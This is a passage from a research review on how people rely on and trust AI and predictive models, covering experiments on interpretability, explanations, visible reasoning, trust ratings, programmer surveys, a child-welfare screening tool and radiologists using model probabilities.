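Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. To be exempt, the software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. FDA guidance from 2022 recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and validation results in plain language. In January 2026 the agency eased its approach to some tools that give only a single recommendation.

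Another US rule came closer to showing model cards to clinicians. From January 2025, the health department required certified health-record software to let users see 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools that came with it, including how well each tool had performed in tests and how fair it was. In December 2025, the department proposed repealing this requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

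None of the experiments described here tested whether legally required disclosure changes how people use a model, and the European duties can't have their full effect until they apply. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect people to follow a model more when they see a high accuracy figure, but little reason to expect the figure to help them spot the model's mistakes. Hospitals could study the effect of the US rule fairly cheaply, because health-record software commonly logs what its users open. They could check how often clinicians opened the information about a tool and whether those who did were better at overriding its wrong predictions, although clinicians who choose to read it may be more careful to begin with.

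## Does understanding a model make people follow it?

Understanding a model usually does not make people follow it more. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely and were worse at correcting its large mistakes. People do follow a language model's answers more when it gives explanations with them, even when the answers are wrong. Explanations have helped people reject wrong advice mainly when they made errors easy to see. People also reject more wrong advice if they have to think about a case before they see the advice.

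### Seeing inside a simple model

Developers can try to make a model understandable by keeping it simple and showing how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City. Most had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

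Some participants saw a model that used two facts about an apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. The researchers either showed participants the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, or hid them. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, and every participant could see all eight facts. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

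After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| Model | Error in guessing its prediction | Distance of own estimate from its prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, workings shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
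| Eight facts, workings shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People understood the two-fact model best when they could see its workings, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-fact model whose workings were hidden. The study was large enough to show that any effect was small. Its published test result implies that understanding the model moved people's estimates at most about $10,000 closer to the model's, which is less than 1% of the average price. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were on these apartments.

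Showing people a model's workings doesn't guarantee that they will understand them. Participants who saw the workings of the eight-fact model were the worst at predicting its output. The workings can also give people reasons to disagree with the model. The two-fact model left out information that participants could see, such as the distance to the subway. The eight-fact model lowered its price estimate for each additional room. This made statistical sense because the model counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, but it could look like a mistake.

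### Missing an obvious mistake

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so its price was far too high. People who could see that figure could have spotted the problem. Yet they priced the apartment at about $1.43 million on average, closer to the model's prediction than the $1.31 million average among people who could not see the model's workings. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave a similar result.

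In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Showing them the model's workings then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons for the change. The first is information overload, meaning that the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd apartment. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without those numbers. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people set their price while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen, and those who understood the model better had guessed higher.

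The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and warned half of them when an apartment was unusual. The table shows the average prices participants gave two apartments that the model overpriced.

| Apartment | Workings shown | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Same apartment, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
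| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| Same apartment, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Among people who got no warning, those who saw the model's workings again corrected it less than those who didn't, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly when they got a warning. The evidence that the warning closed the gap is fairly strong for the first apartment but weak for the second, where the gap shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000, a change that could easily be due to chance.

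This result supports the idea that people hadn't noticed how odd the apartments were, but it doesn't show that too much detail was the cause. Seeing the arithmetic may instead have made the high price look justified, and a warning would have counteracted that too. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some people an equally cluttered screen with no reasons for the price.

In the assembly-line game described earlier, people did benefit from learning which objects the model got wrong. The apartment buyers could see how their model calculated a price, but they had to work out for themselves when it would be wrong.

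### Accuracy and faithful explanations

Many models are too complex for anyone to understand how they work, so developers add explanations of individual predictions, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced a text classifier. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the prediction. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared the effects of faithfulness and accuracy on trust.

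The 286 participants, recruited online, judged whether each of fifteen tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again after seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants also saw the four words that most influenced the label highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check that the influential words reflected how the classifier chose its labels, the researchers cut the tweets down to the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier gave 98% of tweets the same label when only the influential words were left, compared with 74% when only the random words were left.

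The table shows average trust scores from a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averaged across the table, trust varied by about 0.8 points with accuracy and 0.2 points with the type of explanation. This comparison favours accuracy because it includes a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time, which few real users would meet. Raising accuracy from 76% to 97% increased average trust by only about 0.3 points, while random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier by 0.4, but neither kind of highlight raised trust in any classifier.

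The worst classifier was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels. Anyone who understood this could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. Participants rated it much less predictable than the best classifier, although the two were equally predictable. They seem to have based these ratings partly on how often each classifier was right.

The highlights may have made people more willing to follow a mistake. With the 97% accurate classifier, people changed their correct label to match the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, and in 6% when they saw none. But this classifier made only about one mistake per person, and each group had about thirty people, so the difference is only about nine participants.

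### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons to believe the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it, so a reader can follow the whole argument without learning anything about the model.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affect reliance. The 308 US participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants saw answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The links came from Perplexity, an AI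 search engine, and mostly led to accurate information.

The first two columns of results show how often people agreed with the model, and the next shows the share of their final answers that were right. The last column estimates what that share would be if the model were right 90% of the time and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Final accuracy | Estimate for a 90% accurate model |
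|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. At the agreement rates in the table, sources alone lead to more right answers than explanations alone if the model is less than about 75% accurate, and fewer if it is more accurate. Above that level, explanations would help by persuading people to follow a good model, even though people would also accept more of its mistakes.

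Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people usually kept its answer even if they had opened one. They rejected it 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. Participants chose whether to open the sources, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open them.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Contradictions therefore seem to make people less likely to agree, as they did when people read conflicting passages about Nobel laureates.

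However, the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions arose in ChatGPT's output on three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less plausible anyway. People still accepted 70% of these answers, even though the explanations contained the evidence against them.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, and that many explanations fail because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when:

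chance that the advice is wrong × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

The researchers tested this with 731 people recruited through the website Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever its suggestion was wrong.

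In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the path made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Small mazes were easy to solve without help, so the path saved little effort. In the second study, people who received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no path.

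The researchers then made the errors more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may not be zero, but it was clearly far lower than with the other displays.

In a fourth study, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The higher bonus may have made checking more worthwhile. By the formula, if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, that would justify 30 seconds of checking at the higher bonus and less than one second at the lower one.

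On this view, some over-reliance is a reasonable choice. It should become more common as models improve, because each check is less likely to find an error. With a 95% accurate AI, the same check would be worth only 2.5 cents at the higher bonus, roughly the pay for seven seconds of work.

This account fits several of the results above. Someone who sees a model's formula for apartment prices still needs to know the market to tell whether a price is right. Few people can check the facts in a language model's explanation from memory, but a link makes checking easier. Readers can also spot a contradiction without looking anything up. The account doesn't explain why explanations made people accept more wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since people can ignore an explanation that doesn't help them check the answer. The explanations probably also persuaded people that wrong answers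 were right.

Mazes are also an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Few explanations prove anything. In the fake-review experiments, for example, the highlighted words showed what had influenced the classifier, not whether a review was fake. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used explanations that contained a visible error whenever the answer was wrong, whereas a real model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

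### Making people think first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's decisions to make it harder for them to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

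Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after clicking a button, giving their own answer or waiting 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the three forcing methods because they did not differ significantly from one another.

| Help from the AI | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
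|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not detectably improve. Judging from the figures, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right. These were three times as common as the questions it got wrong, so the loss nearly cancelled the gain. If the AI had been right more than about 80% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

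People who followed fewer wrong suggestions tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. The difference was small when people identified the ingredient: accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second. The difference was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement, but few in either group chose correctly.

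In most reliance experiments, participants also give their own answer before seeing the model's advice. In everyday use, a chatbot's answer usually comes before the user has formed one, so these experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice.

### Watching a model reason

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many products show users these steps or a summary. The written steps don't always reflect what determined the answer, so reading them isn't a reliable way to understand the model. The hope is that users will at least notice gaps and mistakes in them.

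*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use a model's reasoning to spot what the model is missing. In the experiment, 752 people from Prolific decided whether to hire each of forty imaginary candidates, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made their own decision before seeing the advice and got no feedback. For the first twenty candidates, both the participants and the model saw ratings for education and experience. For the rest, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating.

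| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the model, first half | Agreed with the model, second half | Gain in accuracy from first half to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the model's reasoning made people agree with it more often, even when they had important information that the model lacked. Making their own decision first did not prevent this. The length of the reasoning did not detectably change how often they agreed, so the effect may come from seeing any reasoning at all.

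Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning led people to make less use of their own knowledge. The agreement figures for the second half support this, but the accuracy gains are harder to interpret. In the first half, the model was more accurate than the participants, so reasoning probably raised their accuracy by making them follow it more. A higher starting point would make the later gain smaller even if people ended up equally accurate.

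Visible reasoning can also contain signs of uncertainty, such as a model rechecking its work. *ReTrace* (2025) was a small study of ways to display reasoning. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated checks, but most linked their trust to understanding the reasoning better. People judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every display, so the questions were too easy to show whether either reaction helped.

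The format of the reasoning also matters, and people may not prefer the most useful one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people arithmetic, factual and logic problems with reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. They put one error in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning.

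People using the preferred formats also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and they trusted these formats highly but were less willing to check them. Lim and colleagues told people to look for errors, which users seldom do unprompted, so their results show how well people can check a model's reasoning but not how often they would.

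## Does trust predict whether people follow a model?

People tend to follow a model more when they trust it more, but trust is an imperfect predictor. Many programmers, for example, use AI tools every day that they say they don't trust. A low trust rating can be a sign that someone is about to reject good advice, and a high one that they are about to accept bad advice. It is less clear whether trust itself makes people rely on a model or mostly reflects how accurate they think it is.

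### Why trust might matter

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) review research on systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. They argue that trust guides whether people rely on a system when it is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. As an example of too much trust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of too little trust, they describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

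Lee and See recommend that trust match what a system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. Trust should also change enough to reflect differences in ability. Someone who gives a 60% accurate model a trust rating of 6 out of 10 and a 95% accurate model a 7 barely distinguishes the two. Trust should also be specific, so that a person can trust a model on clear photographs but not on blurred ones.

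In this account, what people believe about a system shapes their trust, trust shapes what they intend to do, and intentions lead to action. Other things can intervene along the way:

- Self-confidence: people may trust a model but trust their own judgement more.
- Workload and time: people may be too busy to use a system they trust, or too busy to check one they don't.
- Effort: using the system may take more work than it saves.
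- Stakes: in the maze experiments described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more.
- Accountability: people who must justify a decision may prefer their own judgement because they can explain it, or follow the model because they would be blamed for ignoring it.

Lee and See discuss the first three and conclude that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They also cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which is evidence against the idea that trusting people are careless. When a system's reliability stayed constant, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for people with a weak one.

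### Gig drivers and an earnings forecast

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared trust with perceived accuracy in a field study of gig drivers, who choose their own hours on platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. The researchers gave 51 drivers in four US cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The estimates were averages of past earnings for each hour of the week, and the researchers did not present the tool as AI.

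Drivers used the tool for seven days within two weeks and did not have to follow its schedule. Each evening they answered three questions about trust on five-point scales, compared their earnings with the estimate and said how much they intended to rely on the tool the next day. The researchers counted a driver as relying on the tool unless the driver wanted to use it less, paused it or did not complete the next day's survey.

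Among drivers with the same trust score, those who thought they had earned at least as much as the estimate were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool than those who thought they had earned less (p = 0.003). An extra point of trust added only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.389), and the statistical model fitted better without the trust score.

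This is weaker evidence against an effect of trust than it seems, because the 95% interval for the effect of one point of trust runs from about −4 to +9 percentage points. At the upper end, a driver with a trust score of 4 would be 19 points more likely to keep using the tool than one with a score of 2, which is nearly as large as the difference for perceived accuracy.

The researchers also ran a logistic analysis, which they consider more suitable for a yes-or-no outcome. In it, each point of trust raised the odds of continued reliance by about half, and the estimate was 2.3 times its apparent standard error, which would usually count as significant. But there seem to have been almost no lasting differences between drivers in this analysis, so the result is probably less certain than that ratio suggests.

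The measure of perceived accuracy is also unusual, because a driver who earned far more than the estimate counted as finding it accurate. Drivers reported earning more than the estimate 23% of the time, so the result may partly show that people keep using a tool after a good day. The analysis controlled for whether drivers had earned as much as they expected, which made no significant difference.

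The researchers also randomly assigned drivers to four versions of the tool, with about thirteen drivers each. The table shows average trust on the first day and the estimated chance that drivers kept relying on the tool after a day when they earned less than they had expected and less than the tool had predicted.

| Earnings estimates shown | Trust on day 1 | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 3.7 | 32% |
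| Daily totals | 3.1 | 60% |
| Weekly total with a range | 3.9 | 50% |
| Weekly total with a range and hedged wording | 3.2 | 59% |

The two versions with the lowest trust had the highest reliance, and in both it was significantly higher than in the version with only a weekly total. Part of the gap comes from drivers who dropped out; only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days. Chen and colleagues suggest that daily totals and hedged wording gave drivers more realistic expectations, so they kept using the tool even though they trusted it less.

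### Adapting the help to the user's trust

Even if trust doesn't cause reliance, it could show when someone needs help. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with online participants who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through thirty problems, giving an answer before and after seeing a simulated AI's advice and confidence score. They then learned the right answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help with the task.

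These ratings were related to what doctors did on the next problem. When their trust was high, they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in 26% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch fraction, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But they calculated these from the average switch fraction at each trust rating, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switch fraction rises steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating. The correlation between trust and the eleven averages is 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions is 0.19,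 so trust accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those decisions.

The researchers then showed some participants a short explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5. In a separate experiment, they showed some participants a counter-explanation when trust was above 8, giving one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Compared with no explanations, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. The counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%.

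Another experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, instead of the simulated AI. In each group, 30 people answered science questions. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. If the model had also given other answers, the counter-explanation for people with high trust was the reasoning behind one of them.

| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
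|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Final answer right when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

Explanations generally helped less when people saw them on every problem. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before they gave their final answer also reduced over-reliance, even though they received no new information. But telling people with low trust that the "AI is thinking" for ten seconds did not help.

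These figures may overstate the benefit, because they compare only moments when trust was low or high. The explanations could have changed people's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may have come from different people or harder questions than those in the other. Comparing all the problems on which people initially disagreed with the AI avoids this problem. Adapted explanations still did better in almost every case, but the gains from counter-explanations were smaller, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

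The approach also treats high trust as a problem even when it is warranted. The calibrated version of the simulated AI was right 71% of the time, while people working alone got 67% of the science questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. Doubting the AI therefore did little harm. With an AI much more accurate than its users, counter-explanations would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

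### When AI corrects an expert

The person affected by a decision often deals only with a human expert who uses the model. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied how seeing an AI correct such an expert affects people's trust in both. They had 157 online participants each play a student planning courses with a human adviser in a simulated chat.

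For half the groups, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser used a rule book to find the mistake, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that checked it automatically. The AI and the final schedule were always correct. The table shows how likely participants said they were to use the adviser again, on a seven-point scale.

| AI involvement | Adviser made no mistake | Adviser missed an invalid course |
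|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Mistakes reduced people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return. But people who saw the AI correct a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who saw it when there was no mistake to correct. Willingness to return seemed to fall less when AI was involved, but the differences between the three arrangements were not significant. With about 26 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

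The lack of a gain in trust is less surprising given that participants saw the AI make at most one correction, never saw it fail, and may have expected software to know the course rules. Kim and colleagues infer from the trust ratings that people still hold the human expert responsible, but they did not ask participants who was responsible. If they are right, even an expert who fully trusts a tool may hesitate to use it if it shows clients the expert's mistakes.

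### Using tools that people distrust

Widespread distrust of AI tools hasn't prevented programmers from using them widely. In the large annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). The share who did not trust the tools' accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). Only 3% trusted the output highly in 2025, while 47% used AI tools daily (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026).

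If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of respondents in 2025 used AI tools without trusting their accuracy (79% + 46% − 100%). In a smaller 2025 survey of 1,095 developers by the Solidity programming language team, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output, so at least 33% did both.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked when people trust AI output in their work. The table shows the 14,304 responses.

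| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 1% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31% to 87% in one year, counting every answer that expresses some trust. But the 2025 question was about trust in the tools' accuracy in general, so someone who answered "distrust" then could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The new answers fit Lee and See's point that trust can be specific to a task.

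A tool that is often wrong can still save time if its output is easy to check. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code, and an AI tool needs one minute to produce a draft that takes five minutes to check. If 40% of drafts are useless and the programmer then has to start again, the average time is:

1 + 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 minutes

The programmer saves 12 minutes on average while expecting four drafts in ten to fail. If checking took 20 minutes, the task would take 33 minutes on average and the tool would waste time. But checking code sometimes takes more than running it. According to ADTmag, programmers complained in 2025 about output that looked plausible and compiled but wasted their time.

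Programmers also seem to use AI mostly where they can judge its work or where mistakes matter less. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% use it to find bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake could affect customers immediately.

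Some people may also use AI because their employer requires it or because they fear falling behind colleagues. Their use would be weak evidence that they trust it, but these figures don't show how common such cases are.

Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because people who visit the site often are more likely to see the survey. The surveys also measure how many people use AI tools, not how often they accept the output. A programmer who asks for ten drafts a day and rejects nine counts as a daily user but relies on the tool only once a day. Heavy use combined with distrust may also be less common in work that is harder to check than code.

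### Cause or by-product?

If trust causes reliance, designers could reduce mistakes by raising trust that is too low and lowering trust that is too high. If trust results only from how accurate people think a model is, designers would do better to show people how well the model performs. A trust questionnaire would then add little to predicting what people will do.

The gig-driver study supports the by-product view most directly, though its estimates are imprecise. Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment also fits this view, since a better record raised trust ratings and switching by about the same amount. In McGrath and colleagues' study of rent estimates, trust ratings were only weakly linked to how far people moved towards the model's prediction.

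But trust only partly tracks a model's results. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust ratings from the history of each session, such as how often the AI had been right. Predictions from the best of their five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation may arise because people judged the same results differently or started with different levels of trust.

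The success of adapted explanations also doesn't show that trust causes reliance. The researchers changed the explanations, not people's trust, and used trust ratings only to decide when to show explanations. The ratings could be useful for this even if trust doesn't cause reliance. It would help to use the existing data to check whether trust ratings still predicted switching after allowing for the AI's accuracy so far. It would also help to compare the results with those of people given the same number of explanations at random moments.

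Trust may matter more outside these experiments. Lee and See argue that trust depends on how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Most experiments give people no reason to doubt the designers' motives, so trust in them depends mostly on perceived accuracy. Chen and colleagues made their website look unlike any gig platform's so that drivers' experiences with those companies would not affect the results. A driver might well reject the same accurate forecast if it came from a company that profits when more drivers are on the road.

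For now, the evidence supports using trust ratings as a warning sign more than it supports trying to change trust directly. An experiment could test whether trust itself affects how often people follow a model by giving everyone the same advice and accuracy record, but telling some people that the model's owner earns money when they follow it. If those people trusted the model less and switched to its advice less often, even though they thought it was just as accurate, that would suggest trust has an effect that perceived accuracy does not explain.

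## Do professionals follow models at work, and do their decisions improve?

Professionals follow models some of the time, and whether their decisions improve depends on the task. Radiologists screening for breast cancer found more cancers with AI support, but radiologists reading chest X-rays were no more accurate on average when they saw a model's probabilities. Most bail judges who overrode a risk score would have done better to follow it. Across many experiments, people with AI outperform people alone but do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

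Most people in the studies so far were online workers or students, apart from gig drivers, programmers and a few groups of doctors. Professionals have more practice, answer for their mistakes and often know things about a case that the model doesn't. These differences could help them reject wrong advice, but could also make them dismiss good advice, as national security professionals did in Logg and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

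### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation, which the county calls screening it in. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to predict whether each child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or higher, the case also gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

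The county later discovered a fault that had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, often by returning zero where records existed, so some workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. Running this as an experiment would be unethical, because researchers would have to deliberately show workers wrong scores about children at risk.

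The tool changed which cases workers investigated. After it arrived, workers screened in 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. The share of all reports screened in stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

Workers followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all reports that carried the label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

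Workers may not have noticed the errors. They could hear the call and look up the county's records, and a case that deserved a high score would often look serious from those alone. The mistaken labels may still have had some effect, since workers screened in these cases more often than the average report. But most wrong scores were close to the right ones, so these cases were probably riskier than average anyway.

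De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had access to the original records, had time to read them and had learned the job without a score. The study can't show which of these mattered, because all the workers had the same access. Workers hired after the tool is introduced may never learn to judge a case without it.

The study also can't show that workers would outperform a tool that worked properly, because it used the recalculated score as the standard. Some signs suggest that decisions improved after the tool arrived. Social workers opened a new case in 21% of investigations, up from 18%, and the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that call workers dropped.

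### Chest X-rays with a model's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy more directly. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists were also randomly shown a model's probabilities for possible conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The model, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, did not use the history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

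The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but on average no closer to the specialists' answers. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the model lacked.

In the average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The probabilities helped when the model gave a condition a probability near zero, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. They made radiologists less accurate when the model gave an intermediate probability, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent.

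Extra information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the model too little weight and mistakenly treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

A simplified version of their model shows how these mistakes combine. It uses odds, so a 70% chance is 7 to 3, or 2.33:

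final odds = own odds × (strength of the model's evidence)^b

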